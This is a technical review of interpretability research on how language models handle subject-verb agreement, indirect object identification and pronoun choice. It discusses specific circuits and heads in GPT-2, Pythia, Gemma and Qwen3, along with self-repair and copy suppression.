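The head writes that signal along one direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected its outputs for many sentences and found the direction along which the outputs varied most. This direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects, although the method used no singular or plural labels.

They then tried the English direction on Spanish sentences. Adding a multiple of it to L13H7's output made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Apart from the verbs, the model's top predictions hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the direction represents number in both languages, not just the spelling of English verbs. But the researchers chose the multiple by testing different values on separate sentences. The experiment shows that the direction can control the verb, but it doesn't measure how much the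 model's normal agreement depends on it.

In Spanish, the same heads had the same functions, but feed-forward layer 17 contributed more than in English, and some of its neurons were specific to languages other than English. Two related models also each had one main head for number, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only after plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà warn that their results may not hold for other model families or for languages less closely related than English and Spanish.

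### The circuit in Pythia-1b

Pythia-1b also has a head L13H7 that carries the subject's number, but the matching label is a coincidence. The label means only "head 7 in layer 13", and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The two models also learned their weights separately.

Yao and colleagues looked for a circuit in this model with sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". All 16 subjects are human roles, and the verb pairs are "is" and "are", "was" and "were", and "has" and "have". The researchers used 400 minimal pairs to find the circuit and 192 others to test it. They ranked neurons with RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, and added a few by hand that wrote towards number directions found with DAS. Of these 21 candidates, they dropped the three that mattered least. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one head:

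| Job | Components | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Register the number | ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 | at the subject |
| Carry it to the verb | head L13H7 | from earlier positions to the last one |
| Favour the matching verb | eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 | at the last position |

The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals and have no separate signal for singulars. Yao and colleagues tested them on the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns. The neurons' average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 for plurals but stayed close to −0.1 for singulars, about the same as for words that are not nouns.

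They probably strengthen this signal rather than create it. When the researchers replaced the first feed-forward layer's output at the subject with its average, the prediction error for the right verb rose by 0.82 nats, which cuts the verb's probability by more than half on a geometric average. Doing the same in layer 5 made no difference. The researchers left the first layer out of the circuit because removing it damaged the model so broadly, but they suspect the model first works out the noun's number there.

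At the last position, some neurons respond to plural subjects and others to singular ones. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and almost none after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another neuron in that layer has an activation of 1.67 after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". This second neuron may not need a separate signal for "singular", because a neuron can be active by default and switch off when a plural signal arrives.

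Only three of these eight neurons push the model towards the right verb, while the other five push it towards the wrong one. Replacing those five neurons' activations with their averages increased the model's preference for the right verb by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they are part of how the model chooses a verb, but do not explain what the model gains from them.

### How much of agreement the circuit controls

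Yao and colleagues base their scores on the average logit difference between two verbs, which they call the agreement gap. It is +3.48 in the normal run, so the right verb is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. On the other sentence of each pair, the same subtraction gives −3.48 because the other verb is now right.

When the researchers replaced the whole circuit with its average activations, the gap fell to +0.76. The circuit's necessity, the share of the gap that depends on it, is therefore

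(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 ≈ 78%

The right verb was then only about twice as likely as the wrong one. In a second test, they gave the circuit its activations from the other sentence and left the rest of the model alone. The gap fell to −2.29, which means that the model now preferred the verb for the other subject by a factor of almost 10. The circuit's sufficiency, the share of the distance between the two sentences that this swap covers, is

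(3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 ≈ 83%

These are high scores for so few components. The researchers also intervened on L13H7 together with every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last position. This involved about 6,000 times as many neurons but raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

Most of the circuit's effect comes from the head, L13H7. By itself, the head has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, to which the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points respectively. The neurons may still be important, because much of the subject neurons' effect has to pass through the head and so already counts towards the head's score. But a circuit with one strong head and less carefully chosen neurons could also have scored well.

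L13H7 seems to use a single direction for number, like the head in Gemma. Its output has 256 dimensions before the model converts it back to the length of the residual stream. With DAS, Yao and colleagues found one direction in this space whose necessity and sufficiency were both 71%. The other 255 dimensions together scored slightly below zero on both measures. The direction has almost the same effect as the head's whole output, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

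Yao and colleagues say the circuit is one route, through L13H7, and not the complete mechanism. They made several judgement calls in building it and don't guarantee that it is the smallest or best possible. Another head, L15H2, also carries number, as do neurons at the preposition. The circuit leaves out those neurons, although L13H7 takes information from the preposition too. In tests of separate connections, the one from the subject to the last position had about twice the effect of the one from the preposition. The preposition's effect is probably V-composition again, since a word like "near" has no number of its own.

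### New sentences, and one adverb

A circuit found with one sentence pattern might work only for that pattern. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the same components, without adding any, on other kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
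| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects and 36 new verb pairs, with sufficiencies of 82% and 85%. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" made little difference.

The Wikipedia result is encouraging because people wrote those sentences for other purposes. But there are only 80 of them, and they are not a random sample of English, because each begins with "The" and the subject noun, as the artificial ones do. The researchers also changed past-tense verbs to the present and wrote the second sentence of each pair themselves. The circuit remains untested on other kinds of sentences, such as questions or sentences whose subjects lack "the".

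In Pythia-1b, the same components work for "The guard" as for longer sentences, so the model seems to use much of the same mechanism whether or not the subject is next to the verb. The mechanism is not quite identical in the two cases. When Yao and colleagues inserted activations from these short sentences into longer ones, sufficiency was only 53 to 59%, compared with 85 to 93% in the opposite direction.

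The clearest failure came from adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model had no trouble with these sentences, with a gap of +3.70 for one subject and −3.87 for the other. But swapping the circuit's activations only reduced the gap to +0.56:

(3.70 − 0.56) / (3.70 − (−3.87)) = 3.14 / 7.57 ≈ 42%

The model still slightly preferred the original verb, so other components must carry or use the subject's number in these sentences. Yao and colleagues suspect the problem lies with the eight neurons at the last position, which always holds a noun in the original sentences. These neurons may work properly only on nouns. To test this, they suggest keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed and looking for other neurons that take over after an adverb.

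### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia-1b trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, and its developers published copies saved at many points along the way. The copies from steps 256 and 512 always preferred the singular verb, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the model got both sentences right in 99.0% of the test pairs.

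The components behind this behaviour kept changing long afterwards. The table shows how many subject neurons Yao and colleagues needed at each stage to reach 50% on both measures, and each head's score on the lower of the two:

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
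| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The number of neurons fell steeply up to step 18,000 and then partly recovered. These counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, but the drop from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen is far too large to be caused by the counting method.

Meanwhile, L13H7 took over the work of two heads in the last layer. Of the 21 neurons the model needed to detect plurals at step 18,000, 18 were still needed at the end, but path patching showed that their effect passed mainly through L15H7 at first and mainly through L13H7 later.

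Yao and colleagues do not know why this happens. They suggest that the model first assembles a circuit from whatever features help, and that this circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. The earlier layer might also have an advantage, because two layers follow L13H7 and both contain neurons that use its signal. A head in the last layer has little or nothing after it to process its output.

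### Other training runs and other sizes

The earlier layer is probably not the reason, because the work does not consistently move to an earlier layer in other models. Yao and colleagues studied ten training runs of Pythia-410m, a smaller model, that differed in their random seeds. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the most important head stayed the same in four runs. In the other six, the new most important head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. At least one of the top three heads changed in every run.

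The drop in the number of neurons is more consistent. At step 2,000, the ten runs needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons. At the end, nine of them needed between 6 and 58. Several runs needed fewer at some point in between, so a circuit can grow again after shrinking.

Two training runs had sudden setbacks, after which their circuits changed almost completely. One needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, none of them among the original 12, but it kept its ability to choose the right verb. The other lost much of that ability and had to relearn agreement. It went from needing 35 neurons to needing 255, only one of which was among the original 35. One model can therefore solve the same task with different neurons at different times. A list of neurons from one published model may be a poor guide to the next training run, even if the design and data are the same.

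In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had earlier followed agreement and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. The models learned each task after similar amounts of text, and beyond a certain size, larger ones did not learn faster. In models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the researchers then looked for circuits that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger agreement circuits, and the correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72. This fits the earlier finding that larger versions of GPT-2 spread agreement over more neurons.

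Yao and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues for the finding that a circuit's algorithm stays the same while its components change. But Tigges and colleagues tested this in detail only for a different task, in which the model chooses between two names. For agreement, they measured performance, the size of the circuit and how many components it kept over time. Pythia-1b probably still registers, carries and uses the subject's number after the switch to L13H7, but their experiments do not establish this.

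The two groups also seem to disagree about circuit size. Tigges and colleagues saw no clear trend during training, whereas Yao and colleagues saw a large drop. The main reason is probably that Tigges and colleagues counted a whole feed-forward layer as one component. A layer with 500 important neurons then counts the same as a layer with five, so most of the shrinkage would not show up in their count.

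### Attraction errors

By one measure, Pythia-1b became slightly worse at agreement during training. It failed 2 of the 192 test pairs at step 2,000 and 10 at the end, although the average gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48. The late errors all involved a second noun that differed in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues suggest that these are attraction errors, like those people make when they say "the key to the cabinets are".

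People make this error mostly when the subject is singular and the other noun is plural. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* found that GPT-2's preference for the right verb was also weakest for this combination. But GPT-2 preferred the right verb more strongly after plural subjects in every structure, even without a second noun, so a general bias towards plural verbs could explain part of the resemblance. Pythia-1b does not seem to share that bias, since its average gap was slightly larger for singular subjects (3.61) than for plural ones (3.35).

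A second noun can affect agreement even when it comes before the subject. In "The friends that the lawyer likes", the verb agrees with "lawyer", which is right beside it, and the plural "friends" comes earlier. An earlier plural noun greatly weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form when the subject was singular, and strengthened it when the subject was plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would not be affected by the earlier one.

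A model could make such errors in at least two ways. A head may attend to the wrong noun and copy its number along with the subject's. Or the wrong number may already be present where the model predicts the verb. In "The key to the cabinets", the last position belongs to "cabinets", and its vector contains information about that word from the start. If the neurons there respond to that word's number as well as the subject's, the plural noun can weaken the preference for "is" without any head attending to it.

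Theories of why people make agreement errors differ in a similar way. Some hold that the second noun distorts the speaker's sense of whether the whole phrase is singular or plural. Others hold that the speaker searches memory for the subject and sometimes retrieves the wrong noun. The resemblance may point to a shared cause, but a model could make the same mistakes as people for different reasons.

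The experiments on Pythia-1b cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The sentences in each pair contain the same second noun, so patching from one to the other changes only what depends on the subject. To find the source of the errors, researchers would have to keep "key" fixed, change "cabinets" to "cabinet", and see which components change the choice of verb when patched.

Comparing a model's error rate with people's also requires care, because a speaker says one verb, whereas a model gives each verb a probability. The usual test counts the model as correct if the right verb has the higher probability. With a gap of 3.48, the model passes, but if it picked between the two verbs at random according to their probabilities, it would still choose the wrong one about 3% of the time.

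### A circuit that grows with the task

The 19 components in Pythia-1b make agreement look compact. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, arrived at a much less compact picture. He started with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, and prompts such as "Alice", which should continue with "walks" rather than "walk". A circuit of 12 heads was right in 65% of cases, compared with 70% for the full model. He then added heads to handle other kinds of prompt:

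| Kind of prompt | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Pronoun | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Opening word or phrase | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All kinds combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The experiment gives only weak evidence that agreement involves most of the model once the sentences are varied enough. The first task uses only singular subjects, so a circuit that always favoured "walks" would do well without detecting whether the subject was singular or plural. With plural subjects included, the circuit's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

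Several of the other prompts do not test subject-verb agreement. After "Alice does not", "walk" is correct because of "does", and choosing between "walked" and "walk" is a matter of tense. Some of the added heads may therefore handle grammar other than agreement.

The method also tends to produce large circuits. Africa searched only attention heads, although neurons do two of the three jobs in Pythia-1b's circuit. Without those neurons, the search may add many heads that each make up for a small part of their work. It also added heads one at a time, which can miss heads that help only in combination. Africa mentions both limitations and is sceptical of conclusions from the settings where the circuit did badly.

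The roles he proposes for individual heads are also uncertain because several later-layer heads attended mainly to the first token, which was "Alice" in the prompts he examined. These heads may help identify the subject, but the first token is also GPT-2's usual attention sink. Africa acknowledges that they may have nothing to do with agreement. Putting a word such as "Surprisingly" before the name would help distinguish the two possibilities.

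In Pythia-1b, the same 19 components handled relative clauses, new nouns and new verbs, which suggests that varied sentences do not always require a larger circuit. But a single adverb halved the components' sufficiency, and nobody has yet determined how many more would be needed for sentences with an adverb.

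## How GPT-2 picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, after the grammatical term for the person who receives something. They looked for the parts of the smallest GPT-2 that perform the task and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Many later researchers have used this circuit to test their own methods.

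Like interpreting a pronoun, the task involves choosing one of the people mentioned earlier in the sentence. But it is easier, because the right name is the one that occurs only once. The model can find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and write the other. This does not require knowing what giving is, or that Mary is probably a woman.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 single-token first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

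The researchers then tested whether the model relies on repetition by making both names occur twice. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model wrongly preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. GPT-2 usually chose correctly even when both names occurred twice, so it must use some other clue as well.

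### The circuit, step by step

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, both numbered from 0. The table shows where each class of heads works in the example sentence. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Work at | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
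| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | the second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | the last "to" | the second "John" |
| Name-mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | the last "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | L10H7, L11H10 | the last "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | the last "to" | varies |

The model gets from the repeated name to "Mary" as follows:

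1. At "went", the previous-token heads add the information that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", because it followed "John" the first time. Both groups add information about where "John" occurred before.
3. At the last "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information. It becomes part of the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John".
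4. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary". They copy the name and raise its logit.
5. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. The backup name movers normally contribute little.

An induction head usually makes the token it attends to more likely, and here that token is "went". In this circuit, however, the head's output matters because it indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode that position.

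### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues found the heads in the opposite order, using path patching. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing the direct effect of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 on the logits greatly reduced the logit difference, but doing the same for L10H7 or L11H10 increased it.

The first three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the vector of a name after the first feed-forward layer and passed it through each head's output-value circuit. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed.

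Next, the researchers looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then traced the S-inhibition heads' values and keys back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

Most of these early heads behave similarly on other text. On random tokens repeated in the same order, L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. L0H10 was an exception. It mostly attended to the current token, and attended to an earlier occurrence mainly when the token was a name. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the scoring, they replaced L0H10 with L0H5 in their list of duplicate-token heads.

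Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked for the circuit's connections using only the model's weights. Their measure of overlap between heads identified the link from L8H10 to the queries of L9H6, and links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. It was less successful with links to values. None of the 20 strongest ran from a duplicate-token or induction head to an S-inhibition head, although path patching shows that the circuit depends on such links.

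### Avoiding a name or avoiding a place

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original one. Replacing every name with a random one removes the token signal but keeps the position signal. Swapping the first two names, to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", reverses the position signal but keeps the token signal. The table shows the resulting logit differences:

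| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more. Reversing it was enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing only the token signal roughly halved the logit difference. The results are close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

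Each signal counts as +1 if it is original and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. Adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, so the heads probably encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than a fixed position in the text.

### How well the circuit passes its tests

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the difference. This faithfulness score depends partly on how they ablated the other heads. They also left every feed-forward layer intact. When they ablated all the feed-forward layers except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone.

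A circuit of only 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it seemed even more faithful than the larger circuit. But it did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to react similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The larger circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but failed when the researchers searched step by step for the most damaging sets. The worst set left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

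All 26 heads passed the test for minimality, but a few backup heads changed the logit difference by only about 0.04. Removing whole classes from the circuit had much larger effects:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Two previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
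| Three name movers | 2.11 |
| Two negative name movers | 4.07 |

In these tests, the intact circuit started at 2.62 instead of 3.10. The paper does not explain the difference, so the comparisons within the table are more reliable than the exact values. Removing the S-inhibition heads almost eliminated the preference for the right name, while removing the name movers, which write the answer, reduced it far less.

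### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their output. The negative heads lowered the right name's score less than before, and L10H7 even began to raise it. Several heads that had contributed little now contributed a lot. This compensation is called self-repair.

The eight backup name movers are the heads outside the other classes that contributed more than 2% after the removal, a cut-off that Wang and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend more to the repeated name.

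Direct logit attribution, which measures what a head adds in a normal run, shows that the name movers contribute most of the preference for "Mary". Ablation alone would suggest that they hardly matter, because it measures how much the model depends on a head when other heads can adjust to its removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

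self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating the head by replacing its output with an unrelated one removes that contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop is less than half of the head's direct contribution.

Researchers measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families and found it for many heads in later layers, so it is not limited to sentences about Mary and John. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model predicted the right token better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by assuming that other components always make up for a fixed share of the lost effect, such as 70%.

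Part of the effect doesn't involve other heads or neurons at all. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the final vector by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the vector shorter, so the new number, *S*′, is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond to it, the change in the logit is

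(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 15 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing a head's contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, but cancel less when a component is missing.

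It is still unclear why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts. But Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### Why some heads lower the right name's score

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why GPT-2 has heads that work against the right answer by looking at what one of them, L10H7, does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just occurred. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The paper calls this copy suppression.

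The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head's output-value circuit suppresses most. For 95.7% of tokens, the head's query-key circuit matches a prediction of the token more strongly to that token than to any other.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its attention to tokens the model was already predicting strongly and the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. The model's probabilities shifted 23.1% as much as when they removed the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for the other 76.9%. That share is unusually high for an explanation of one head on such varied text. But the explanation does not specify how strongly the head acts in a given context, and the evidence for similar heads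 in other models is less detailed.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already occurred, so L10H7 suppresses it. The head suppresses copied words whether or not copying is right. On repeating sequences of random tokens, for example, it lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. The term "negative name mover" therefore describes only one case of the head's more general behavior.

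Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. When the name movers are missing, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, and attributed 39% of the total compensation to the two negative heads. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name and copy it more.

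Wang and colleagues suggested that negative heads help GPT-2 hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In line with this, McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They warn that this could be a side effect, as the head may have developed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

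### One task, more than one circuit

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over different wordings and both orders of the names. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each sentence the model completed correctly. They started with 3,000 sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders.

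Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends from one token to another. It splits the vectors at those tokens into pieces, each of which is what one earlier component wrote along one direction that the head's query-key circuit can read. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, called signals, become the circuit's connections. ACC++ then repeats the process for the earlier heads that wrote them. It needs only one run of the model, on a single sentence.

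Franco and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-2 circuits by the share of their combined signals that both contained. The circuits formed two distinct groups, one for prompts where the right name came first, as in "When Mary and John", and one for prompts where it came second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The wording otherwise made little difference. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which components each circuit contained, so much of the difference lies in what the components pass to each other.

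The name mover L9H9 is the clearest case. It has the same job in both typical circuits, but the signals that shape its queries in one circuit have a negative cosine similarity with those in the other, so they point in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions. Another head, L5H9, receives almost the same signals in both circuits.

Some of this difference follows from the original account. If the signal from the S-inhibition heads marks the position the name movers should avoid, it has to change when the names swap places. Wang and colleagues showed this in an experiment where a signal from a sentence with the other name order made GPT-2 choose the wrong name.

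The new circuits also show that the model uses a property of the right name to find it, as well as avoiding the repeated one. Wang and colleagues had not traced the name movers' keys, because they expected the vector of a name so early in the sentence to contain little information relevant to the task. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, Franco and colleagues found four heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the last "to", and L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This cannot work when the right name comes first, and L9H9 then seems to rely on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

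The evidence for these labels is weaker than the evidence that the signals differ. A language model wrote the labels after seeing texts in which each signal was strong. The label "second item in a pair" came mostly from code and formulas in which "2" follows "1" or "y" follows "x", so applying it to two people takes some interpretation. In a larger automatic test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had labels that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random ones. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes a feed-forward layer to write a signal, and the size of its circuits depends on the chosen threshold.

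The original classification of heads largely holds. ACC++ circuits overlap heavily with those found by path patching, and L8H6 and L9H9 do roughly what Wang and colleagues described. But the same head can find the right name in different ways, which a single diagram of 26 heads doesn't show.

The split by name order doesn't hold in every model either. In Pythia-160m, circuits grouped mainly by wording, so "While they were working" and "While they were commuting" led to different circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, neither wording nor name order separated the circuits cleanly, and Franco and colleagues suspect that the model responds to finer details of each sentence.

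## How models choose and interpret pronouns

GPT-2 can choose between Mary and John by finding the name that occurs only once. Choosing a pronoun takes more than that, because it depends on who or what the earlier words refer to. Researchers have studied three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- **Predicting a pronoun for a known person.** After "Mary is a good cook, isn't", the next word should be "she".
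- **Linking a pronoun to its antecedent.** "When John saw Mary and her sister" already contains "her", which the model has to connect with Mary.
- **Keeping a person's pronoun when another person intervenes.** If a text calls a technician "he" and then a customer "she", the next pronoun for the technician should still be "he".

Researchers can read the model's answer to the first and third tasks directly from its next word. For the second, linking, they have to look inside the model or infer the link from what it predicts later.

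### From a name to "he" or "she"

Mathwin and colleagues made an early attempt at the first task in a 2023 hackathon project. They ran the smallest GPT-2 model on prompts like the one about Mary the cook and used ACDC to search for the connections it needs. In the altered prompts, they replaced the name with "That person", which removed any clue to gender. The resulting circuit used only 5% of the model's combinations of head and token position and did about 65% as well as the full model. Another circuit did better than the full model.

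The 5% is less impressive than it sounds, since most tokens in such a prompt probably don't matter for the pronoun. Neel Nanda, who judged the projects, also suggested using a name of the opposite gender as the replacement. "That person" isn't a name, so the search may pick out heads that merely detect a name. Replacing "Mary" with "John" would isolate gender better.

A model may link "Mary" with "she" in much the same way as it links "nurse" with "she". Both associations come from training text, but the second is a stereotype and often wrong. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used ACDC and two other methods to find which parts of the same model were responsible for its gender bias, and reduced the bias by changing those parts.

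### One person or a group

Dang and colleagues studied when a model treats two people as a group. They first measured preferences on about 350 prompts such as "When John saw Mary and David, he waved at", subtracting the probability of the singular pronoun from that of the plural one. Their regression implies these differences when the two people have different genders:

| Whom or what John saw | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
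|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Positive numbers mean that "them" is more likely. Earlier psychology experiments found similar preferences in people, who use plural pronouns more readily for two things of the same kind and for things joined by "and" rather than "with".

To find the components responsible, the researchers used their 300 "sister" and 300 "bike" sentences. They kept only the "sister" sentences for which the model predicted a plural pronoun, and patched in outputs from the "bike" sentences. In another version, they changed "and" to "with" instead. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

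Layer 23 was the only attention layer with a direct effect on the probability of the plural pronoun. Two of its heads had the largest effect, and the researchers traced their input back to earlier heads:

| Head | Proposed job | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| L13H6 | Link pronouns to antecedents | from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John" |
| L17H9 | Group the pair | from the last word to all of "Mary and her sister", but not to "bike" |
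| L23H12, L23H13 | Select the pronoun | from the last word to "Mary" and "sister", or to "Mary" if the other noun is "bike" |

The selection heads resemble GPT-2's name movers, which also attend from the last position to possible answers. In GPT-2, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing their queries, but replacing the selection heads' queries at the last position had no effect in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing their keys and values at "sister", the second noun, greatly reduced the probability of the plural pronoun, so the choice depends on what the model has stored there. The stored values came partly from heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21, with L17H9 contributing most.

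### Which of these roles the experiments support

The role of the selection heads is the best supported, because patching them changed the prediction directly. The more strongly these heads attended to "sister" relative to "Mary", the more the model preferred the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. These correlations add less support than their size suggests, because Dang and colleagues appear to have combined "sister" and "bike" sentences. Attention and pronoun choice both differ between the two kinds of sentence, and that alone could produce a high correlation.

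The evidence that L17H9 groups the pair is weaker. The patching experiment concerns what this head contributes at "sister", but the attention pattern that suggests grouping occurs at the last word, "at". Information cannot move to earlier words in a GPT-style model, so the head's output at "at" cannot affect the value stored at "sister". The head may behave similarly in both places, but the pattern doesn't show that. Heads in Qwen3-1.7B also share keys and values in pairs, so patching shared values cannot separate the effect of L17H9 from that of the other head that uses them.

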